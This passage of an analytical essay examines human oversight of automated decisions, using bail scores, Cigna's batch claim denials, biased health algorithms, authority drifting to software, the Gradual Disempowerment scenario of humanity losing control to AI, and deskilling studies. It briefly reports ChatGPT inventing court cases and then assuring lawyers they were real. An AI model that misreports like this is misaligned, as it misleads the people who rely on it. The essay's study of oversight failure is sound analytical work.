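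This justifies overriding a prediction only on strong evidence, though supporters of human decisions sometimes take it as a licence to override whenever a case feels unusual. A 90 per cent chance that the professor goes out means odds of nine to one. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a new fact should reverse the prediction only when it is more than nine times as likely to turn up on a night he stays in as on a night he goes out. A broken leg easily meets that test, but a remark that he seemed tired wouldn't. Meehl's answer to the question in his title was that people who have a formula should very seldom use their heads instead.

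In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and overrule more correct predictions than wrong ones. They suspected that more cautious clinicians might do better than the formula, but had too little evidence to say so. Field studies of overrides and a meta-analysis of human-AI combinations have since tested the idea properly. A lender could allow overrides only for rare, checkable facts that clearly settle the matter, such as a payslip the software has misread. But most of the saving came from officers not opening files, and they would have to open them to find such errors.

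### Accurate at what?

Every comparison so far chooses an outcome in advance and scores how accurately each decider predicts it, so a clinician or judge who was pursuing a different aim is marked wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised that a judge may care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, or may worry about racial inequity, and they checked whether the model's gains came at the expense of such aims. But they could check only the aims they had data on. If a judge released a risky defendant because he was the sole carer for two children, the comparison would still count the release as a mistake.

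Better data wouldn't fix this, because predicting a fact is a different task from judging what to do about it. *Judging facts, judging norms* notes that courts use predictions of reoffending to reach judgments about bail, sentencing and probation. In its experiments, one group recorded whether something had certain factual features, such as whether a photograph showed clothing that a dress code forbade, and another group judged whether it broke the rule. The first group's answers implied more violations, so a model trained on them would be harsher than the people it was meant to replace. Even if the lender's software predicted twelve-month repayment perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether that is the right target.

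The defenders mostly agree, and reply that people should argue about the goal, write it down with its trade-offs, and then let the system decide individual cases. Dawes's favourite example was the Denver police, who wanted a new bullet in the 1970s and ran into fierce public opposition. The two sides had been arguing about which bullet was better overall. Researchers instead asked the policymakers which qualities mattered, and the policymakers settled on stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated each bullet on these qualities without being asked which bullet they preferred. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the qualities equally. The winning bullet stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it.

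The Denver case shows that the division of labour can work, and can even settle a dispute that holistic judgment had made worse. It helped that there were only a few bullets, that experts could measure what people cared about, and that the council could see the winning bullet before approving it. In contrast, a lender that writes down its goal approves thousands of decisions it hasn't seen, and seeing some of them would have led it to write the goal differently.

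## The case for moving human authority from single cases to design and deployment

The manager who raised the lender's cut-off from 90 to 92 changed 100,000 recommendations a year. A loan officer who handles fifty borderline applications a day sees 12,500 a year, and she changes a recommendation only if she notices something wrong with it. Some critics of automated decisions conclude that laws requiring a human sign-off on each case give people authority over the wrong decisions. They would rather have people decide whether an organisation should use the system, what it should predict and what evidence would justify it. They also think case-level sign-off can do harm, because it reassures everyone that somebody is checking.

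Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes this argument about the public sector. He collected 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings from around the world. By "human oversight" he means a person's judgment when the software produces a particular prediction, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" involvement, which roughly means that the reviewer can overrule the software, understands how it works and considers all the relevant information.

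### What reviewers can't do

Green's first objection is that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. A token click can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions, and officials who have real discretion often use it badly. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges have often erred in the other direction, overriding recommendations to release defendants and treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Many of the documents recommend explaining the software's output to reviewers, but in some experiments explanations made people trust it more even when it was wrong.

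Green thinks a general reason for this is that agencies buy software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. It is harder to judge when the more accurate software is wrong than to make a prediction of your own.

The evidence Green cites is mixed. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors, and people can work better with software if they have to commit to a view before seeing its answer. Green says it is an open question how much oversight could improve, though he doubts that training and design could fix it completely.

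### A safeguard that makes bad systems easier to adopt

His second objection is that a reviewer who can't catch the errors still makes the system look safe. Agencies can then adopt software that nobody would accept without a reviewer.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores when sentencing. The court worried that the scores might be wrong or biased, so it required warnings to accompany them and told judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If a score never changes a sentence, courts have no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's original worries return. A defender of the ruling could argue that a score might properly tip a close case, but its quality would then matter a great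 deal, and Green's complaint is that the court should have examined that quality more closely.

Green applies similar reasoning to overrides. Some official guidance treats constant agreement with the software as a sign that nobody is really reviewing its output, which implies that reviewers should override it fairly often. Green replies that an agency whose software needs that much correction should improve it or stop using it. This seems right for common errors but too hasty for rare ones, such as the one in Meehl's broken-leg example.

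An agency can also cite human review selectively to defend its algorithm. Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support jobseekers get. It has promoted the algorithm as objective and precise, and has answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion" that staff must review.

### Who takes the blame

Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a plainly incorrect facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. The chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have done better, but he thinks the people who chose the system bear more of the responsibility.

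*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the same pattern in older technologies. The operator takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off emergency pumps during an accident because they thought the reactor had too much cooling water, when it had too little. Newspaper headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and the tank the operators used to infer it stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

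Aviation rules can build in this kind of blame. US regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the failure counts as the pilot's. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft. The crew failed to recover from a stall, and all 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had started replacing them on other planes.

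Elish's cases show how an operator can get the blame, but she chose them to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often this happens. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public blamed its software. By the time the accidents became widely known, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

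A person may even be included in a system mainly to take the blame. *Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) uses "quasi-automation" for systems that are fully automated except for a person who acts as a rubber stamp. In one example, border police search passengers picked out by an algorithm. Officers may ignore its suggestions in theory, but Wagner thinks they very rarely would, partly because each search also tests whether the algorithm works. If a search is wrongful, the officer is personally liable, but the software's developers are not.

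Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation. Most concern what the reviewer lacks, such as time, training, information, support or the authority to change the outcome. Another is that she has to adapt to a system that should be designed to serve her. The most unusual is that she bears heavy legal liability. An organisation that makes a powerless reviewer answer for failures may have hired her to take the blame.

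Organisations also have a legal reason to include a human reviewer, since a token reviewer can exempt a decision from the rules on full automation. Wagner would extend those rules to quasi-automated systems, and the SCHUFA ruling and Britain's 2025 Act have since moved in that direction. He would also give reviewers more time and power. This is a milder remedy than Green's, since Green first asks whether the agency should be using the system.

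### An error that no single file shows

American health systems use software to find patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, which its users treated as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, because Black patients have less access to care. Correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

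Suppose a nurse reviews the score of a woman with diabetes and failing kidneys who rarely gets to see a doctor. The software predicts that the woman's care will cost little next year, and it is probably right, so the nurse will find nothing wrong if she checks the prediction against the woman's records. She might still notice how ill the woman is and override the score, but that would help only one patient and wouldn't show whether the case was an exception or part of a pattern. To find the pattern, someone has to compare health by race among many patients with the same score.

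The researchers did that, then took their findings to the manufacturer. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of costs and active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure. This design change reduced an error that reviewers could otherwise have kept overriding one patient at a time.

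But a design decision had also caused the error, which outside researchers exposed. Moving human authority to the design stage would have helped only if someone there had thought to compare cost with illness.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled these reviews. Its PXDX system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") compares the test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flags any pair that isn't on an approved list. Former employees said company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took ten seconds to sign fifty.

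According to internal records, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of roughly seventy doctors working full time for those two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone getting care. It declined to give further details.

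If the former employees are right, the doctors formally decided each claim, but almost all the real authority lay with whoever maintained the list. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without review. In a presentation, the company estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and acknowledged that it would "create a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. A regulator could ask whether that decision was medically sound and who had approved it, but questioning a doctor who signed the denials would reveal little about either.

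Supporters of having people decide individual cases could instead conclude that states should enforce the review their laws already require. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who led the system's development, said that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more doctors. He was objecting to the cost of the safeguard, and supporters might reply that patients are owed it anyway.

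The Cigna case is also a problem for people who trust institutional review. A former executive said the team had sent its idea to Cigna's legal department, which approved it. The design was therefore reviewed, but the reviewers worked for the company that stood to save money, and by his account they decided only whether it was legal.

### Justify the system, then put it to the public

Green would make approval much harder to get. In the first stage of his proposal, an agency must justify in writing its plan to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. He would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the software was. For the rest, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the software, given what is at stake. The table shows who should decide in each case.

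| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy software | Mostly or only people, with software where rigorous research shows it helps | Only people |
| More trustworthy software | Mostly or only software | Mostly or only people, with software where rigorous research shows it helps |

Software is trustworthy here if the agency has tested it thoroughly for the task, outsiders can inspect its code and data, and it predicts something worth predicting. The health software would not have met the last condition. The plumber's loan is harder to classify. If the lender cares only about repayment, the decision needs little discretion, but if the lender also wants to support small tradespeople, the decision may need a lot.

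If the agency wants people and software to work together, it must also show that the combination works. Green suggests experiments with ordinary volunteers first, because they are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the system. The agency must also plan to monitor the results after launch, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece published by FedScoop, adds that someone must have the power to suspend the system.

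In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and can't use the software until the public or an elected body approves. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. City departments there must report on any surveillance technology they want to use, and the city council discusses the report at a public meeting before approving or rejecting it. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the procedure they already use for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how the final version responds to them. A council can still approve a report without properly examining it, as a clerk can with a refusal.

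People who think the more accurate decision-maker should decide, whether human or software, will object that Green puts the burden of proof on software. If an agency can't show that software improves its decisions, officials go on deciding without it. In New York's bail courts, that default would preserve the inconsistency between judges that Kleinberg and colleagues measured. Green says that agencies can improve human decisions in other ways, but he doesn't require unaided officials to pass the tests he sets for software.

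His second stage also depends on having a public to ask, which a private lender doesn't have. Banks do have regulators, and some have begun to talk in similar terms. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that regulators had warned that having people check individual outputs was an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, software that produces text and other content. According to the article, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered it more important to retain overall accountability. The regulators wanted firms to make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before the technology arrived.

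*BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported in February that firms had told the Bank much the same. They thought existing controls were under strain as these systems moved into core processes. Firms would save money by needing fewer reviewers, so their view deserves some caution. The regulators have no such interest, but their remarks are not rules. Making an executive responsible for a process is also a much smaller step than Green's public vote.

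### Nobody to appeal to

Suppose a city council approves benefits software after a careful public debate, and the software stops a woman's housing payment because of a mistake in her file. The council can't hear her case, and the fact that it followed the proper procedure when it approved the system doesn't help her. She needs someone who can look at her file and restore the payment.

Green rejects simply removing human oversight, and his scheme leaves people in charge of decisions that need a lot of discretion. But he shares the worry that a right to human review after the event does little for people who never use it. Health insurance figures support him. PBS reported that American insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of them, or roughly 100,000. Cigna expected appeals against 5 per cent of its PXDX denials.

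Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he would have needed a test to document one. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Someone with less medical knowledge or patience would probably have paid the bill.

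In a later report, ProPublica cited a congressional committee chair's figures for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within the public insurance scheme for older Americans). Members appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance, and about 80 per cent of those refusals were overturned. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the figures don't show that most refusals were wrong, but many people would have lost out if there had been nobody to appeal to.

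Some legal scholars therefore want human involvement both in single cases and in design and deployment. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, argues that the right has failed in all its aims, from accuracy to dignity. He would add ways for people to shape and contest automated decisions before, after and "above" the point where a reviewer usually sits. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* proposes that organisations' assessments of their systems also set standards for reviewers' competence, knowledge and moral character.

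The lender's credit committee could commit to approving the software only if it paid for officers with the time and authority to reverse refusals. It could then ask for monthly figures on reversals. If officers were overturning a third of the appealed refusals to self-employed applicants, that pattern would give the committee good reason to suspect the model, which no single appeal could do. This arrangement would cost much less than the 200 officers needed to read every file, and it would suit decisions that are numerous, similar and fairly easy to correct. It works less well for a dismissal or an arrest, where much of the harm is done before anyone can hear an appeal.

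## The case that authority drifts to the system whatever the sign-off rule says

The lender's credit committee can look for trouble in the monthly figures on reversals. But if software picks those figures, drafts the summary and recommends what to do, the committee may know little more than a loan officer with a minute per file. Pessimists think this can happen at any level of an organisation, because control drifts to whoever or whatever knows enough to propose an answer, even when a rule requires someone else to sign off. If so, moving human authority from single cases to design would move the problem without solving it.

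### Too late to turn it off

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the American mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that building a machine does not guarantee that people can control it. One of his examples was a checkers (draughts) program. The programmer had chosen which features of a position it considered, but the program adjusted their weights itself by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat the person who wrote it.

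Wiener thought people could probably understand any machine eventually, but he worried that they might do so only after it had finished its task, when criticism could no longer change anything. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner can stop it whenever he likes, but by the time he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier, he is bankrupt. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he gets no feedback from them about his position, so he falls over.

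The lender could have the same trouble with loans that fail in month fourteen. The committee can withdraw the software at any time, but when the first of those loans fail, the lender will already have made more than a year's worth of others on the same terms.

Wiener also doubted that anyone could have a helper who was both completely intelligent and completely obedient. He suggested that clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome must often have dominated their less intelligent masters.

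Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He was still unworried in 1962, when his *Artificial Intelligence* called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel has a good answer to the comparison with slaves, but not to the example of the bottle factory, which did exactly what its owner had told it to do. Wiener advised that people who can't interrupt a machine in time had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

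### Calculation and judgment

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, was more worried that people would hand over their judgment willingly. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. He was dismayed when some psychiatrists thought it could develop into automated therapy.

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum distinguished between deciding, which a computer can do by calculation, and choosing, which takes judgment. Calculation can find the best way to reach a goal, but asking whether the goal is worth having requires judgment, which he thought depended on living a human life among other people. John McCarthy, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered that there was nothing. Weizenbaum objected that even if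 a computer could reach a judge's conclusions, people ought not to give it the job.

This is a moral argument about what to delegate. But turning a question into a calculation can also shift authority, as it did when the lender's managers stopped debating whom to serve.

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, a paper about today's language models, Sarma (2026) argues that a system that only maximises a score can weigh one thing against another but can't treat anything as simply forbidden. A pilot whose instruments contradict each other may stop trusting them and take over, while an autopilot goes on calculating from them. Sarma also claims that professionals who must review such a system's output while meeting performance targets end up checking it against criteria instead of exercising judgment.

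The lender could avoid part of this problem by placing a fixed rule outside the optimiser, such as a ban on lending to anyone under 18 whatever their score. Sarma answers that no list of rules covers every situation that calls for judgment. The claim about professionals is harder to settle by argument, since it is about how people behave under pressure.

### The emperor's red brush

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) takes evidence from imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide while officials gained much of the practical power. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to hold all executive power himself. But no emperor could read everything the provinces sent, and a body called the Grand Secretariat came to read the documents and attach a draft reply to each. The emperor could approve a draft with a few strokes of red ink, but to reject it he had to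 work through the matter and write a better one, so the draft usually became the decision.

Emperors of the earlier Tang dynasty used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first. If news of a famine reached him after he had approved a military campaign, it could not affect that decision. Niu sees the same danger in systems that search an organisation's files and pass a few results to a language model to summarise. The lender's committee could check every document the summary cites without learning that the search had left out the analyst's warning about a recession.

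The histories show how this can happen but not how often, because Niu chose them as illustrations. Niu also tests a narrower idea, that digitised administrations deal with failures internally before the public hears of them, using ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. Countries were less likely to have any AI failure recorded in a public database after their government services became more digital. A rise of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 index of digitisation went with a fall of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. Among countries with recorded failures, the number per person had no clear link to digitisation.

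This is weak evidence for drift. The main estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and a second estimate that is significant rests on only six countries. The index measures online public services, not who controls decisions. Digitised governments may also make fewer mistakes, and Niu accepts that the data can't rule this out.

Niu's conclusion is more conditional than the paper's title. Authority tends strongly to drift when a ruler has too much to check, but institutions can resist this. For example, the lender could require its search system to keep a list of the documents it found but left out, with a reason for each.

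### How an approver loses control

Aghion and Tirole's model shows how real authority can move without anyone breaking a rule. A boss and a subordinate must choose one project, or none, from several that look alike at first. Some are so bad that a person who can't tell the projects apart would rather choose none. The boss investigates and learns what every project is worth with probability *E*. Otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate learns the same information with probability *e*. The boss has formal authority throughout.

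If the boss is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it because, by assumption, it is no worse for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The subordinate therefore has real authority when only he is informed, which has probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

At the lender, the boss could be the head of lending, the subordinate the software, and the projects possible changes to the lending rules. Suppose that at first she has time to investigate properly and the software is mediocre, but a few years later she has far more proposals and the software is much better.

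| | At first | A few years later |
|---|---|---|
| She learns enough to choose (*E*) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| The software learns enough to propose (*e*) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| The software has real authority, (1 − *E*)*e* | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Nothing changes, (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The software's real authority has risen from 20 to 81 per cent, though the head of lending still signs every change and can refuse any of them.

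This can happen even if she isn't lazy. Let *B* be the value to her of her favourite project, and let *α* be the fraction of that value she can expect from the project the software ranks highest. If she learns nothing, she can expect *αeB*, so the benefit of being informed is (1 − *αe*)*B*. With *α* at 0.8, that benefit is 0.60*B* when *e* is 0.5 and only 0.28*B* when *e* is 0.9. The better software more than halves the value of her own checking, so it makes sense for her to do less of it. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency also lead a boss to check less.

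But she may be better off with less control. Ignoring her time, she can expect (0.6 + 0.2*α*)*B* in the first column and (0.1 + 0.81*α*)*B* in the second. The second is larger if *α* is above about 0.82. So if the software's objective matches the lender's closely enough, it can be sensible to approve most of its proposals without much checking. To show that drift does harm, pessimists also have to show that the match is worse than it looks, or that it will get worse.

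### Software isn't an ambitious employee

The subordinate in the model may prefer a project because it helps his career or saves him effort. Software has no career, so Samuel's point applies, but its proposals can still differ from what the lender wants, because it optimises a proxy objective or because the vendor designed it to serve the vendor's own interests.

In the model, the boss also has a reason to hold back, because an employee who expects her to overrule him has less reason to investigate. An organisation can therefore gain by giving its managers more than they can supervise. Software doesn't investigate less when its proposals are rejected, so the head of lending can check it more often than she would check a good analyst. This weakens the case that authority drifts to the system.

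Other differences between software and the model's subordinate strengthen the case for drift. The subordinate admits when he has learned nothing, but scoring software may produce a confident number for an applicant unlike any in its data. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Sarma, the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. For software like this, *e* may measure how often it produces something that looks fit to approve.

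The assumption that the subordinate's preferred option never leaves the boss worse off is also doubtful, since a change to the lending rules could lose a great deal of money. Aghion and Tirole point out that an uninformed boss may then keep some power by refusing to approve anything until the subordinate gives her verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful option. The head of lending could reject any rule changes that arrive without results from loans made before the last recession. That takes much less time than redoing the software's analysis, though she has to keep rejecting them even when everyone is in a hurry.

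### Why one careful lender may not be enough

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry from single organisations to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. If AI does most of the work, other governments could also listen to their citizens less. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and even explain the existing ones. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave humanity permanently powerless, and could even end in extinction.

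In their account, competition can produce this outcome even if nobody wants it. Two lenders might each prefer that a loan officer review every refusal, but the plumber needs his van by Friday and will borrow from whichever answers first. The table gives invented yearly profits.

| | Rival reviews refusals | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Lender reviews refusals | £10 million each | Lender £5 million, rival £12 million |
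| Lender doesn't | Lender £12 million, rival £5 million | £8 million each |

The lender earns more by dropping the reviews, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so each earns £8 million instead of the £10 million each would earn if both kept their reviews. A lender that keeps its reviews out of principle while its rival drops them earns £5 million and may eventually go out of business. A rule requiring both lenders to keep their reviews would solve the problem.

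The argument depends on whether reviews reduce a lender's earnings. If customers avoided lenders that made careless refusals, the lender with reviews might earn more and would need no rule to protect it. Kulveit and colleagues expect human oversight to become a serious disadvantage as AI improves, but this is a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while people still added something useful, competition might favour firms that kept them. Niu's mechanism could still operate if progress stalled, since it only requires more documents than a person can read. AI companies compete fiercely with one another, so their conduct is a more direct test of the competition argument.

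### Taking authority back

An organisation can withdraw a system that works badly, but it may tolerate the faults if withdrawal is expensive. Aghion and Tirole consider an arrangement in which a subordinate acts without approval and the boss can stop him afterwards at a cost, so she intervenes only when she would lose more by letting him continue. If replacing its software would cost the lender £2 million, the committee has a financial reason to tolerate any fault that costs less. The replacement cost is likely to rise as loan officers leave or lose practice at deciding unaided. The lender can limit it by keeping some officers who still decide cases themselves and an older system ready to run.

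Governments have withdrawn harmful systems, but often late. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients and left them to prove they owed nothing. The Dutch tax authority's fraud software treated dual nationality as a sign of risk, and in practice its case officers rarely rescued the families it flagged. Australia scrapped Robodebt in 2020, and the Dutch government resigned over the benefits scandal in 2021, so people still had the authority to act. But as Niu notes, both countries had highly digitised administrations, and the harm built up for a long time before it became a political crisis. These cases support Wiener's warning about late criticism much more strongly than the claim that nobody can take authority back.

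Organisations also have long experience of governing experts they can't match. Aghion and Tirole observe that shareholders have limited control over boards, and that a president in practice controls few of the executive branch's decisions. A hospital board can't perform surgery, but it can check a surgeon's results, ask for a second opinion and dismiss her. Some of these methods work better on software. The lender can run its model on 10,000 old applications overnight, change one fact in each and run it again. Others work worse, since a second copy of the same model isn't an independent opinion, and software can't lose its licence or go to prison.

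Kulveit and colleagues would add that the experts have always been people, who could refuse an order and who depended on the society they served. This difference is serious if AI replaces nearly all of them, but it matters less at a lender that uses software for van loans and employs people for most other things. A boss who steps in only on important matters hasn't necessarily lost her authority either. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because she has chosen to leave the small matters alone. But she has to be able to find out which matters are important, and she could lose that ability if software decided what reached her desk.

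Regulation can deal with competition by imposing the same delay on everyone. Airlines compete hard on price, but regulators limit how long their pilots may fly without rest. Niu thinks that competing firms are unlikely to pause voluntarily before risky approvals, and that governments should require them to do so through regulation and the terms of government software contracts.

Kulveit and colleagues regard such rules as mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it. In the example, a lender that secretly dropped its reviews while its rival kept them would gain £2 million a year. If the regulator caught one such lender in four, the fine would have to exceed £8 million to make evasion unprofitable on average. They also warn that countries that restrain AI may fall behind those that don't, and that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping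 the whole process.

The international problem is much harder for some decisions than for others. Britain can apply the same rule to every lender, British or foreign, that wants to lend to a British plumber, so it can protect him without an agreement with any other country. It can't apply its rules to a rival army's software, because that army doesn't need a British licence.

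## Does relying on a system weaken people's ability to judge without it?

A lender that keeps a few loan officers in case its software fails is relying on people who rarely get to practise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These are mostly watching the controls and taking over when something goes wrong, and taking over can require more skill than routine operation. But skills fade without use, so someone who was an expert before the plant was automated may be a beginner again when they have to step in. Bainbridge also warned that the plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never have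 had those skills.

A loan officer may do badly without the software because she has lost a skill she once had. A newer colleague may do just as badly because he never learned it, which The Next Web's *Never-skilling* treats as the more awkward problem for employers. Or both may still have the skill but make less effort because they are used to help. An employer couldn't tell these causes apart from one bad afternoon without the software, but the remedies differ, since someone who is only making less effort may need no retraining.

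### Nineteen doctors without their software

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on her screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at Polish clinics that introduced such a tool. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies that they performed without AI, some in the three months before the tool arrived and the rest in the three months after, when they were using it for other patients.

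The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier patients and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. If adenomas were equally common in both groups, about six more patients in every hundred went home with an undetected growth. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education publisher, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall appeared in several clinics and among most of the doctors.

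Nobody randomly assigned these doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower after the tool arrived, compared with about 27 per cent in the raw figures. Age and sex therefore don't explain the fall, but workload might. The clinics performed many more colonoscopies once they had the tool, and tired or hurried doctors find less. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, advised caution about blaming AI alone. A comparison with similar clinics that never got the tool would have helped, because a fall there too would have pointed to another cause.

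Even if the tool did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget how to do something they had done 2,000 times. They may have looked less carefully because they had got used to the software marking adenomas for them, and Budzyń and colleagues describe an effect on doctors' behaviour. The effect on patients is the same either way, but a hospital can probably correct a careless habit faster than it can retrain a doctor.

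Some readers take a study by Okumura and colleagues as evidence that people learn from working with AI and lose no skill. Both this and the opposite finding could be right, because people can learn from software that points out what they have just missed, but can also stop looking for themselves if the software always gives its results first.

### Learning less, or trying less

Randomised trials avoid the Polish study's main weakness, because chance decides who gets the AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran one at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that handle several tasks at once. Each engineer had to build two features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that would write the correct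 code if asked, and the other half had none. All then took a quiz on the ideas they had just used.

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that the engineers with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without. (Its chart shows the second figure as about 65, which fits better with the gap of 4.15 points out of 27 reported by Engineer's Codex, a programming newsletter.) The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so a typical engineer with AI scored below roughly three-quarters of those without. It was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill an engineer most needs when checking an AI's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

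The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin suspect is how they learned. How people used the assistant seemed to matter too. Twelve engineers mostly had it write or repair their code, and they averaged less than 40 per cent. Twelve others asked it to explain things, and they averaged at least 65 per cent, about as well as the group without AI. But the engineers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have asked more questions and would have done well anyway.

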